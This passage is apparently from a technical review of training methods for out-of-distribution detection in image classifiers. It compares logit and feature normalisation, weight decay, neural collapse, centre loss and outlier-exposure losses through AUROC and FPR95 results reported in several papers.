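The small change in the ratio can't by itself explain why the logit penalty cost 18 points of AUROC. Wei and colleagues mention that training became difficult and sometimes failed to converge when λ was large, so the penalty may have damaged the directions of the logits too. The feature penalty was mild enough not to affect accuracy. It lowered AUROC by 1.6 points but slightly improved FPR95, from 53.4% to 50.9%. (The baseline feature lengths in that comparison match the ones *T2FNorm* reports for CIFAR-100, while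 the detection results are for CIFAR-10. The paper's CIFAR-10 baseline has shorter features, but nearly the same ratio, 1.13.)

### Normalising the features

T2FNorm normalises the feature vector z, the input to the final layer, instead of the logits. During training, it divides z by its length and by τ = 0.1, so every feature vector has length 10 when it enters the final layer. The network does the same when it classifies a test image, but when it scores the image for OOD detection, it divides z only by τ.

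Regmi and colleagues moved the normalisation from the logits to the features because LogitNorm allows the final layer's weights to be close to zero. Dividing the logits by their length cancels the overall size of the weight matrix W, so shrinking the weights doesn't raise the loss. In their ResNet-18s, the positive weights averaged 0.03 with LogitNorm, 0.11 with ordinary training and 0.28 with T2FNorm. They argue that small weights of similar size let irrelevant features influence the logits, which makes the outputs for OOD images less predictable.

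These are their average AUROCs over three architectures and nine OOD sets:

| Training | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 92.0% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| LogitNorm | 95.8% | 86.7% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| T2FNorm | 96.2% | 96.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

T2FNorm improves both scores on both datasets. Its large lead over LogitNorm on energy may be partly due to the scale of its logits. Dividing the features by 0.1 before scoring makes the logits about ten times larger, which affects the ranking in much the same way as the lower energy temperature Wei and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10.

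T2FNorm also separated the lengths of ID and OOD features the most. In the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ID features were 1.13 times as long as OOD features after ordinary training, 2.8 times after LogitNorm and 6.0 times after T2FNorm. For CIFAR-100, the ratios were 1.15, 1.4 and 2.9. On this network, T2FNorm also raised MSP's AUROC less on CIFAR-100 (4.2 points) than on CIFAR-10 (5.8 points), but the averages over all three architectures don't show this difference. Accuracy changed little, with the ResNet-18 reaching 94.8% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, 94.1% after LogitNorm and 94.9% after T2FNorm.

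The normalisation has to come at the last hidden layer. Applying it after the first of the ResNet-18's four stages gave an AUROC of 43.2%, and applying it after the third gave 76.6%, both well below the result of ordinary training.

### Feature length as the score

Haas and colleagues use the simplest version, dividing z by its L2 norm during training, with no temperature. At test time, they use the norm of z before the division as the OOD score. The table shows the effect on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the unnormalised result first.

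| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 93.7% → 92.6% | 77.8% → 97.4% | 81.0% → 88.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% → 94.1% | 85.8% → 98.6% | 77.7% → 90.4% |
| VGG16 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 82.4% → 95.8% | 84.4% → 88.4% |
| Compact transformer | 96.4% → 96.4% | 62.2% → 92.0% | 70.9% → 89.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 88.2% → 89.2% | 82.1% → 88.4% | 82.2% → 85.5% |

The normalised ResNet-18 had lower accuracy than the unnormalised one because it trained for only 60 epochs instead of 350. After 60 epochs, an unnormalised network reached 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 65.6% on SVHN. Training the normalised network for 350 epochs raised its accuracy to 93.4% and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 89.7%, but lowered its AUROC on SVHN to 96.0%.

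The method worked less well on a harder dataset. With a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose from 65.7% to 85.4% on SVHN but fell from 63.5% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy dropped from 46.5% to 39.9%.

Haas and colleagues found that the choice of score made little difference in a normalised ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the feature norm reached 97.4%, the maximum logit 96.9% and MSP 96.8%, and on CIFAR-100 all three were within 0.1 points of each other. Before computing MSP, they had to shrink the features, because the long vectors pushed nearly every image's highest probability to 100%. They chose the amount of shrinking using test data. MSP then rose almost linearly with the feature norm. Normalisation had made feature length the main difference between ID and OOD images, and a longer z also raises the logits.

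### Why length becomes informative

According to Haas and colleagues, ordinary cross-entropy training pushes feature vectors towards equal lengths, which leaves little information in the norm. Normalising the features gives every vector the same length before it reaches the final layer, so training need not equalise the lengths of the original vectors z.

They add an argument about gradients. Multiplying z by a positive number doesn't change z/‖z‖, so it doesn't change the loss. The loss is therefore flat in the direction of z, which means that its gradient is at right angles to z. By Pythagoras, a step δ at right angles always makes the vector longer:

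‖z + δ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖δ‖²

Adding a step of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 increases its length only to 10.05. After 300 such steps, each at right angles to the current vector, the length is 20. So images whose features move a lot during training should end up with long features. The same reasoning applies to the logits under LogitNorm, because its loss does not change when the logit vector f is scaled by a positive factor.

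A real network can't move one image's features independently, because training changes weights that all images share. Haas and colleagues use this to extend the argument to new images. They suggest that training most often adjusts the weights that respond to features shared by many images, so a long z indicates an image with many of these features. They speculate that an OOD image has fewer of them and so gets a shorter z, but leave the causal test to future work.

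One test of the link between movement and length grouped CIFAR-10 training images by their final feature norm and measured how far their features had moved from one epoch to the next. The longest features had moved most, but only when training used normalisation. But a long vector covers more distance than a short one when both turn through the same angle, so the test would show some link even if the argument were wrong.

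Haas and colleagues found that normalised training made ID features much longer than ordinary training did. In Regmi and colleagues' ResNet-18s, it instead reduced their average length from 6.16 to 0.90. Weight decay is a likely reason, since it shrinks the weights at every step and the normalised loss doesn't penalise a shorter z. Detection improved greatly in both studies, so the improvement can't depend on ID features growing. In both, OOD features became much shorter relative to ID features.

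### Normalising again at test time

If the network also normalises z when it computes the score, every input has the same feature length and only the direction is left. Regmi and colleagues compared the two options on a T2FNorm ResNet-18, and the full results are in the supplement to *T2FNorm*. These are some of MSP's AUROCs, with the average over all nine OOD sets in the last row:

| OOD set | Normalised at scoring | Not normalised at scoring |
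| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 91.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| SVHN | 93.7% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Average of nine | 92.7% | 96.5% |

Average FPR95 was 48.7% with normalisation and 19.7% without it. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an average AUROC of 90.7%, so about two of the 5.8 points gained come from better directions and the rest from length.

This loss affects scores that use length. The usual k-nearest-neighbour score and Mahalanobis++ normalise the features at test time anyway, and can still use their directions. It is less clear whether training with normalised features improves those directions for distance scores. Haas and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs that normalised features in both training and testing and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) pairs normalised features with a Mahalanobis score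 taken from several layers and reports better detection than with centre loss, but the methods it compares differ in more than normalisation.

### Feature collapse and Extended Logit Normalization

Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm damages the features in two ways. The first is dimensional collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm, the training features varied mostly along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. An OOD image that differs from the training classes along one of those other directions would then be hard to detect from z.

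The other is origin collapse, in which OOD features gather near the zero vector. Ding and colleagues trained a network with only two features so they could plot them, and SVHN images clustered around the origin even with ordinary training. They argue that LogitNorm strengthens this effect because the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector z, so dividing by the first is much like dividing by the second. Their proof requires that z have no large component in directions that don't affect any logit. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has hundreds of such directions, since it has 512 features and only ten classes, but the lengths they measured were close to proportional.

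It is debatable whether origin collapse is a defect. The norm works as a score in Haas and colleagues' networks because OOD features are short, and Regmi and colleagues deliberately aim for short OOD features. Short features could hurt the plain Mahalanobis score, though, because it can accept a vector of zeros as ID. For other distance scores, the loss of directions seems the more serious problem.

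LogitNorm also lowered accuracy, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, each with the shorter of two training schedules. With MSP, it improved far-OOD detection on all the datasets but worsened near-OOD detection on all but CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, AUROC rose from 85.2% to 91.5% for far-OOD images and fell from 76.0% to 74.6% for near-OOD ones. Performance fell most for scores that reshape the activations, and the drop was severe for ReAct.

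Their correction, Extended Logit Normalization or ELogitNorm, replaces τ‖f‖ with the average distance from z to the decision boundaries. If k is the predicted class, then

D(z) = average of (f_k − f_c) / ‖w_k − w_c‖ over all classes c other than k

Each term is the distance from z to the boundary where classes k and c have equal logits. Suppose there are two classes with weight rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no offsets. The feature vector (5, 1) has a logit gap of 4 and lies 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 from the boundary. The vector (8, 4) is longer but has the same logit gap, so it lies at the same distance.

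The method needs no temperature because training can set how large the scaled logits are through W. Doubling W and the offsets doubles the logits but doesn't move the boundaries, so D(z) stays the same and the scaled logits double. LogitNorm removes the effect of W's size, so it needs τ to set the scale.

Ding and colleagues point out that LogitNorm's divisor is zero only at the origin, while ELogitNorm's divisor, D(z), is zero across a 503-dimensional region of the ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space. They conclude that their loss prevents features from collapsing to a point. Their proof establishes the region's dimension, but not that training moves any features into it. Better evidence for their conclusion is that ELogitNorm's features varied more evenly across directions than LogitNorm's.

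These are the AUROCs for ResNet-18s with ordinary training, then with ELogitNorm:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0% → 92.9% | 80.3% → 79.7% | 77.8% → 84.5% | 83.3% → 83.1% | 90.1% → 93.6% |
| GEN | 88.2% → 92.4% | 81.3% → 79.0% | 79.7% → 84.6% | 83.7% → 81.7% | 91.4% → 92.8% |
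| ReAct | 87.1% → 92.3% | 80.8% → 78.0% | 80.4% → 85.0% | 81.9% → 78.6% | 92.3% → 93.1% |
| SCALE | 82.6% → 92.4% | 81.0% → 78.9% | 81.4% → 84.9% | 84.8% → 80.8% | 94.0% → 95.2% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 90.6% → 92.6% | 80.2% → 80.1% | 82.4% → 82.8% | 81.6% → 82.7% | 93.2% → 96.1% |
| fDBD | 90.6% → 91.9% | 81.2% → 79.5% | 80.1% → 85.4% | 83.2% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 94.5% |

ELogitNorm improved every score on CIFAR-10, including k-nearest-neighbour. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, all six scores got slightly or clearly worse, so the supplement's own figures contradict its statement that ELogitNorm consistently helps with both near-OOD and far-OOD images. ELogitNorm preserved accuracy better than LogitNorm did. With the longer schedule, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and half a point better on ImageNet-200.

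Most of the drop in near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 comes from CIFAR-10 images. MSP's AUROC fell from 78.5% to 76.0% on these, but rose from 82.1% to 83.4% on Tiny ImageNet. This would make sense if the length of a feature vector reflects how many familiar features an image contains. CIFAR-10's cats and trucks share many features with CIFAR-100's mammals and vehicles, so their feature vectors may also be long. The same explanation fits the small drop that Haas and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 with a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, but neither paper tests it.

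### The four kinds of score compared

Abrahao states as a general rule that training methods which improve logit-based scores tend to worsen feature-space scores, and vice versa. The paper's LogitNorm networks fit this rule weakly. Energy gained 3.5 points and MSP 1.7, while k-nearest-neighbour lost 1.0. K-nearest-neighbour usually ignores feature length, so it doesn't benefit from the length differences that help the other two. But ELogitNorm improved both MSP and k-nearest-neighbour on CIFAR-10, and normalising the features improved the feature-norm score by far more than LogitNorm worsened k-nearest-neighbour. So the rule doesn't hold for normalisation in general, and it fails most clearly for the feature norm.

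The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the value for ordinary training first in each cell. The test sets differ between papers, so only the change within a cell is meaningful. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies measured.

| Training method | MSP | Energy | Feature norm | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit-length penalty | 91.6% → 73.3% | – | – | – |
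| Feature-norm penalty | 90.7% → 89.1% | – | – | – |
| LogitNorm | 91.6% → 96.9% | 93.1% → 96.1% (tuned temperature); 92.0% → 86.7% (untuned) | – | 90.6% → 89.7% (k-nearest-neighbour, near-OOD) |
| T2FNorm | 90.9% → 96.2% | 92.0% → 96.2% | – | – |
| L2 feature normalisation, ResNet-18 | 96.8% on SVHN (rescaled features, no matched baseline) | – | 77.8% → 97.4% (SVHN); 81.0% → 88.7% (CIFAR-100) | – |
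| ELogitNorm | 88.0% → 92.9% (near-OOD) | – | – | 90.6% → 92.6% (k-nearest-neighbour, near-OOD) |

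## Weight decay and within-class compactness

Normalisation removes the length of z or of the logits from the loss. Weight decay limits length indirectly, by adding a penalty on the size of the weights:

loss = (cross-entropy) + (λ/2) · (sum of the squared weights)

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and subtracts η times the cross-entropy gradient. With the common settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995, so a weight whose cross-entropy gradient is always zero loses 39% of its size in 10,000 steps. If the gradient term keeps increasing a weight's size, the weight settles where the increase at each step equals the shrinkage.

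### Shorter features, similar ranking

The effect of smaller weights compounds from layer to layer. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases or batch normalisation, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 multiplies z by 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and the logits by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. These factors are the same for every input, so the ratio of ID to OOD feature lengths doesn't change.

The feature norm, the maximum logit and k-nearest-neighbour distances would then rank inputs exactly as before. The Mahalanobis distance would too, because Σ shrinks by the same factor as the squared distances. Only the MSP and energy rankings could change, as they do when the temperature changes.

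In practice, weight decay is less uniform, but the feature-norm penalty in the previous section came close to this case. It shortened ID and OOD features by similar factors and had little effect on AUROC.

OOD features can have smaller norms than in-distribution features even without weight decay. In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, and images from several OOD sets still tended to have smaller feature norms than the CIFAR-10 test images.

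### How weight decay tightens the classes

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, analyse a simplified network in which weight decay acts only on the final layer and on the batch normalisation just before it. Batch normalisation gives each feature a fixed spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor, so weight decay shortens the features by shrinking these factors. If ‖z‖ is the typical length of a feature vector and ‖w‖ that of a row of W, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

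log(1 + (C − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · ‖w‖ · C/(C − 1)))

A network reaches this value only at neural collapse. Without weight decay, it can always lower the loss by lengthening z or w. Once weight decay limits both lengths, the network can lower the loss mainly by changing their directions, so that the features of each class line up and the classes spread apart.

Adding the penalty to this formula and minimising the sum gives the best logit gap for a training image. These are the values for ten classes:

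| Weight decay λ | Best logit gap | MSP | Feature length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 8.75 | 0.999 | 4.99 |
| 0.005 | 6.44 | 0.986 | 4.28 |
| 0.05 | 3.99 | 0.858 | 3.37 |

Weight decay therefore makes the optimal logit gap finite, as label smoothing does, but at ordinary strengths this gap is much larger than the 4.51 that is optimal with smoothing of 0.1. Multiplying λ by 100 shortens the features by only a third. At λ = 0.316 the optimal gap reaches zero, and the loss is lowest when the network's output doesn't depend on its input.

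Pan and Cao's main theorem shows that when a network's loss is close to the minimum, the average cosine between features of the same class must be close to 1 in most classes. The guarantee gets stronger as the weight decay strength λ increases. In their experiments on synthetic data, small networks with batch normalisation also collapsed more under stronger weight decay.

The theorem describes how collapsed a network must be at a given loss, not how many training steps it takes to get there. According to earlier theory cited by Haas and colleagues, cross-entropy alone is enough to produce collapse, even without weight decay.

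### What happens to classes outside the training set

None of this determines where OOD features go. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) studies this through continual learning, in which a network learns one group of classes after another. It proposes that images of old classes behave like OOD images once those classes are no longer in the training data.

To test this, they split the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups and trained on one group at a time. The mean features of the classes being trained on span a small subspace of feature space. Soon after training moved to a new group, the mean features of the old classes had almost no component in the new group's subspace, just like those of classes the network had never seen.

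Their first theorem covers training after collapse, when the cross-entropy changes features only within the subspace, so only weight decay acts on the rest. The average feature of an OOD class lies outside the subspace and is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step. With their usual ResNet settings, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, training on one group takes about 15,600 steps and would shrink this average by about 15% at most. Weight decay five times as strong would shrink it by more than half.

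Weight decay also has an opposing effect. It limits the length of the ID class means, which reduces the spread of OOD features around their average because that spread grows with the length of the means. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure how separable two classes are by the squared distance between their averages, divided by their combined variance. Weight decay reduces both the distance and the variance, so it can make two OOD classes easier or harder to tell apart. In their experiments, which of these happened depended on how they presented the groups to the network.

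This result is about telling one OOD class from another, and it does not establish how well a score separates ID from OOD images. Individual features can be long even when their average is close to zero. For example, the vectors (5, 0) and (−5, 0) average to zero, but each has length 5. The theorem lets the spread of OOD features grow with the ID class means, so the feature norm could still fail as a score.

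The analysis also defines an OOD class as one whose average feature is orthogonal to the subspace. This definition excludes some of the hardest cases, such as the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats in Li and colleagues' three-class network.

### Detection with and without weight decay

No published study appears to sweep weight-decay strength and compare MSP, energy, feature-norm and distance scores on the same networks. The closest evidence comes from Zhou, who used a single detector to compare DenseNets trained with weight decay of 0.0001 and with none.

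Zhou's detector works on the features z of a trained classifier. One small network reconstructs z from the logits, and another reconstructs the logits from the softmax probabilities. The detector flags an input as OOD if the reconstruction errors are large or the top probability is low.

| Training set | AUROC with weight decay | AUROC without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
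| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 98.0% | 95% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 77% | 72% |

The AUROCs are averages over five OOD sets. Zhou argues that the detector works best when ID images get probabilities very close to 100%, and that weight decay keeps these probabilities lower. MSP could behave differently, because confidence on OOD images may rise as well. Still, in this comparison detection clearly improves while accuracy falls by four or five points.

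Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has no controlled test of this kind. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 87.3% for a network with dropout and 86.7% for an ordinary one. But the dropout network also used a different score, computed from 20 passes with units switched off at random, and was six points more accurate.

### Centre loss

Weight decay tightens classes as a side effect, whereas centre loss does so directly. Its usual form adds the squared distance between an image's features and a learned centre for its class:

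loss = (cross-entropy) + (α/2) · ‖z − c_y‖²

Here c_y is the centre for the correct class y. *Don't Collapse Your Features* compares training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with centre loss (weight α = 0.01) and without it. The features combine the outputs of an early and a late stage. The OOD images come from SVHN, from 50 CIFAR-100 classes unlike those in CIFAR-10, and from random noise.

| Measure | With centre loss | Without |
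| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 93.40% | 93.11% |
| AUROC, SVHN | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| AUROC, noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| AUROC, average | 93.66% | 94.83% |

Removing centre loss improved detection on all three sets, but the comparison uses only one run of each version. Five runs with centre loss had average AUROCs from 92.09% to 94.48%, so changing the random seed can shift the average by more than the 1.17-point gain. The single run without centre loss still beat all five. The clearest difference is on CIFAR-100, where it scored 90.79% and the five runs averaged 89.30%, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

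The score is also unusual because a small network computes it from the Mahalanobis distance, the largest cosine with a class mean and the entropy of the prediction. This network is trained on 5,000 SVHN images and random noise as examples of OOD inputs. Leaving out the SVHN images barely changed the average for the centre-loss version, from 93.66% to 93.77%. (The paper's text describes this rise as a decline.) So the result probably doesn't depend on the SVHN images, but we can't tell from it which of the three ingredients centre loss affects.

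The study proposes two reasons why tighter clusters might hurt. One is that they compress the space between classes, where OOD features could otherwise stand out. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own measurement that the ratio of between-class to within-class spread rose from 2.5 to 7.5, which means the gaps widened relative to the size of the clusters.

The other explanation is that a few directions come to dominate Σ, which makes the Mahalanobis distance unreliable. This is more plausible, partly because the method adds 0.00001 to every variance to keep Σ invertible. If the features of a class have a variance of 0.000001 along some direction, a deviation of 0.01 would add 100 to the exact distance, but it adds only about 9 with the correction. Tightening the classes further barely increases the distance for a given deviation. The study didn't test either explanation.

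The effect of centre loss may also depend on the score. In Zhang and Xiang's CIFAR-100 experiment, centre loss worsened detection with the best cosine but improved it with the feature norm.

### An entropy term that keeps features apart

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) try to prevent neural collapse in the encoder, so that its features stay varied enough for learning new tasks, and to cause it in a later layer, so that each class's features cluster tightly for detection.

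Their regulariser relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the features of every class shrink to a point, the entropy falls towards minus infinity, so a term that rewards high entropy resists collapse. They estimate it from the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in the batch:

entropy loss = −average of log(distance to the nearest neighbour)

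The method first scales the encoder's features to length 1, so the network can't increase the distances by making the features longer. A nearest-neighbour distance of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the distance loss, and a distance of 0.05 contributes 3.00. The full training loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.05 times the distance loss.

The encoder feeds into a projector, which has two layers with fixed weights based on the equal-angle arrangement of neural collapse. The classifier receives the projector's output, scaled to length 1. Harun and colleagues trained three networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. For transfer, they trained a new classifier on the frozen features to recognise each dataset's own classes. For detection, they used the energy score. Each table cell gives the result for the encoder, then for the projector.

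| Network | Within-class spread, relative to between-class | Transfer error | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG17 | 2.18 / 0.39 | 41.9% / 66.4% | 87.6% / 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 / 0.34 | 47.7% / 63.1% | 86.2% / 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 5.77 / 2.75 | 52.6% / 63.5% | 90.9% / 83.2% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was better for detection and worse for transfer. The same pattern held across the layers of the VGG17, where the correlation between collapse and detection was 0.77. But later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways too, so these comparisons can't establish that collapse causes the better detection.

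Changing one part of the VGG17 method at a time gives better evidence. Removing the entropy term, which keeps the encoder's features apart, raised the projector's FPR95 from 65.1% to 67.5%, so the term did not harm detection at the projector and may have helped a little. Letting the projector's weights train raised FPR95 to 74.0%, and leaving out the scaling to length 1 raised it to 68.9%. These last two changes also made each class less compact.

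However, tighter classes did not always mean better detection. A projector with one layer instead of two had slightly tighter classes, with a relative spread of 0.375 compared with 0.393, but its FPR95 was 87.4%. A wider projector had the tightest classes, with a relative spread of 0.320, and an FPR95 of 69.7%. The vision transformer also detected OOD images better with the full method than with ordinary training, although its classes were slightly looser.

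The improvement over ordinary networks is large, but the baseline is very poor. Without the method, FPR95 was 94.9% for the VGG17 and 97.4% for the ResNet-18, about what a random score would give. Harun and colleagues trained all their models with label smoothing of 0.1, which may partly explain why the energy score did so badly.

### Does collapse help or harm detection?

Later papers cite the same research group for opposite views on whether neural collapse helps out-of-distribution detection. Harun et al. and Lanzillotta et al. cite *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) as evidence that it helps. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar et al., 2026) cites the group for the view that collapse harms detection.

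The group's two papers use different scores. The 2022 paper normalises z in both training and testing, fits a Gaussian to each class, and uses the resulting density to detect OOD images, so the score depends only on the direction of z. Normalisation made the classes collapse earlier in training and improved detection, though Haas and colleagues do not claim that collapse is the only cause of the improvement.

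The 2024 paper uses the length of z before normalisation as its score. Collapse harms this score by tending to make the lengths equal. With normalised training, however, the lengths of ID features became more varied over time. Haas and colleagues also say that their method does not need collapse to work.

The two findings are compatible because normalised training can make the directions of features within a class more alike while making their lengths more different. More similar directions suit density and distance scores, while more varied lengths suit the feature norm. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2025) also relies on direction, because it found that clusters of ID features, once centred, line up closely with the rows of W.

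Clustering each class's features tightly around one direction can still harm a distance score if training removes the dimensions along which OOD images differ. Ding and colleagues raised this concern about LogitNorm, and Yang, Kar and colleagues study it in training sets whose images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Features that identify the domain don't help to tell its classes apart, so training with cross-entropy does little to preserve them. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that weight decay and dropout make the network more likely to discard these features, but they infer this from theory.

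They prove that distance scores, MSP and energy all lose sensitivity when two conditions both hold: ID and OOD features look alike within the subspace that separates the classes, and both vary little outside it. On six of their eight datasets, the features of a ResNet-50 varied along only about as many directions as there were classes. The second condition held only partly, though. In 38 of 40 comparisons, OOD features had a larger component outside the subspace than ID features did, so some usable information remained.

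Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned a network on one domain after it had been pre-trained on varied images. As fine-tuning went on, its features varied along fewer directions and FPR95 tended to rise. To counter this, they trained the network to reproduce some of DINOv2's features, leaving out those that separate the classes. On images from other domains, this lowered a ResNet-50's average FPR95 by 11.6 points with the Mahalanobis score and 12.9 points with the k-nearest-neighbour score. Some of the gain may come from what DINOv2 learned from its much larger training set, rather than only from the greater variety in the features.

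More varied features do not always improve detection. DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of only 1.09% on images from other domains, but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain. Detecting a satellite photograph among tissue slides requires features that ordinary training tends to discard, while detecting an unknown type of tissue requires features that separate tissue types.

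## Training losses that use outliers

The regularisers covered so far use only in-distribution (ID) images in training, so they affect the scores of OOD images indirectly. Outlier training adds examples that stand in for OOD inputs, either real images from outside the ID classes or artificial features. The loss can then lower a chosen score on these examples. The examples can't cover every input a network might receive, so researchers test on OOD sets kept out of training.

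### Uniform predictions

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the network to spread its probability evenly over all C classes whenever it sees an outlier:

loss = (cross-entropy on ID images) + λ · (average of −log p_c over all C classes, on outliers)

The outlier term is smallest when every class has probability 1/C, the lowest possible MSP. Lee and Cheon interpret label smoothing as outlier exposure because it applies this term to ID images.

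The term also has an exact link to the energy score. Since log p_c = f_c − S_E, averaging over the classes gives

outlier term = S_E − f_mean

For an outlier with logits (4, 1, 0), the energy score is 4.07 and the average logit is 1.67, so the term, which is their difference, is 2.40. Its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. A gradient step applied directly to the logits leaves their average unchanged, so it reduces the term by lowering the energy score. A loss designed for MSP therefore tends to lower the energy score of outliers too.

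Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned already trained classifiers for ten epochs with λ = 0.5. The outliers were small web images for the first three classifiers below, and images from thousands of other ImageNet classes for the last two. The table gives MSP's average AUROC on OOD sets not used in training.

| Training set | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
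| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The method also worked on text. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, AUROC for a classifier of questions rose from 82.1% to 99.3%.

### Energy margins

Liu and colleagues act on the energy score itself. They add two squared penalties to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

ID image: max(0, m_in − S_E)²

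outlier: max(0, S_E − m_out)²

For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues chose m_in = 23 and m_out = 5, so ID images that score above 23 and outliers that score below 5 incur no penalty. Their earlier example images had energy scores of 11.19 (CIFAR-10) and 7.11 (SVHN). If the first were used in training as an ID image and the second as an outlier, their penalties would be 139.5 and 4.5, so at first the loss would mostly raise ID scores. Liu and colleagues also tried a single penalty on the difference between ID and outlier scores, but the scores themselves then did not stabilise.

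This loss does not necessarily improve MSP. An outlier with logits (10, 0, 0) has an energy score of 10.00. Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers the score to 5.00 and removes the penalty, but MSP stays at 99.99%.

The original results use a WideResNet and six OOD test sets:

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
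| Ordinary, energy | 91.9% | 33.0% | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 98.3% | 8.5% | 85.2% | 58.1% |
| Energy margins, energy | 98.9% | 3.3% | 88.5% | 47.6% |

The last two rows differ in both the loss and the score, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores on CIFAR-100 networks trained with outlier exposure. On far-OOD images, MSP reached 81.4% and energy 84.1%, so part of the advantage of energy margins may come from the score.

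In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared the methods on a more specialised task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The network was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, and the outliers were 1,600 varied photographs. None of the three test sets appeared in training.

| Training and score | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
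| Ordinary, MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary, energy | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy margins, energy | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

The energy score was nearly useless on cars and flowers until fine-tuning created the margin. The exact size of the gain on flowers is uncertain, because Shah elsewhere gives MSP's AUROC there as 58%. That is almost exactly 100% minus 41.5%, so one of the two figures may have the ranking reversed, though the gain is large in either case.

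Fine-tuning for energy, a logit-based score, improved a distance score as well as the energy score itself. On flowers, it raised the AUROC of the cosine distance to the five nearest training features from 81% to 98%.

Shah also tried adding a sixth class for outliers and got at least 99.9% on all three test sets. He treats this as an upper bound because it uses labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy margins used the same images, also labelled as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had found such a class less effective than uniform targets. The leaf task may suit an outlier class unusually well, since every ID image shows an apple leaf and the outliers don't have to look like one.

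### Short features

Dhamija and colleagues aim at the length of z. Their Objectosphere loss keeps the cross-entropy on ID images and the uniform target on outliers, and adds a weighted length term:

ID image: max(0, ξ − ‖z‖)²

outlier: ‖z‖²

With a minimum length ξ of 10, an ID feature of length 7 adds (10 − 7)² = 9 to this term, an ID feature of length 12 adds nothing, and an outlier feature of length 3 adds 3² = 9. The loss therefore lengthens ID features that are shorter than ξ and shortens outlier features, whereas a penalty on the length of ID features alone shortens both.

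The uniform target can already shorten outlier features, because a zero vector gives equal logits if the final layer has no biases. These are the average lengths for the MNIST network with two features, trained with handwritten letters as outliers:

| Training | ID length | OOD length | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| Uniform target | 50.1 | 1.5 | 33 |
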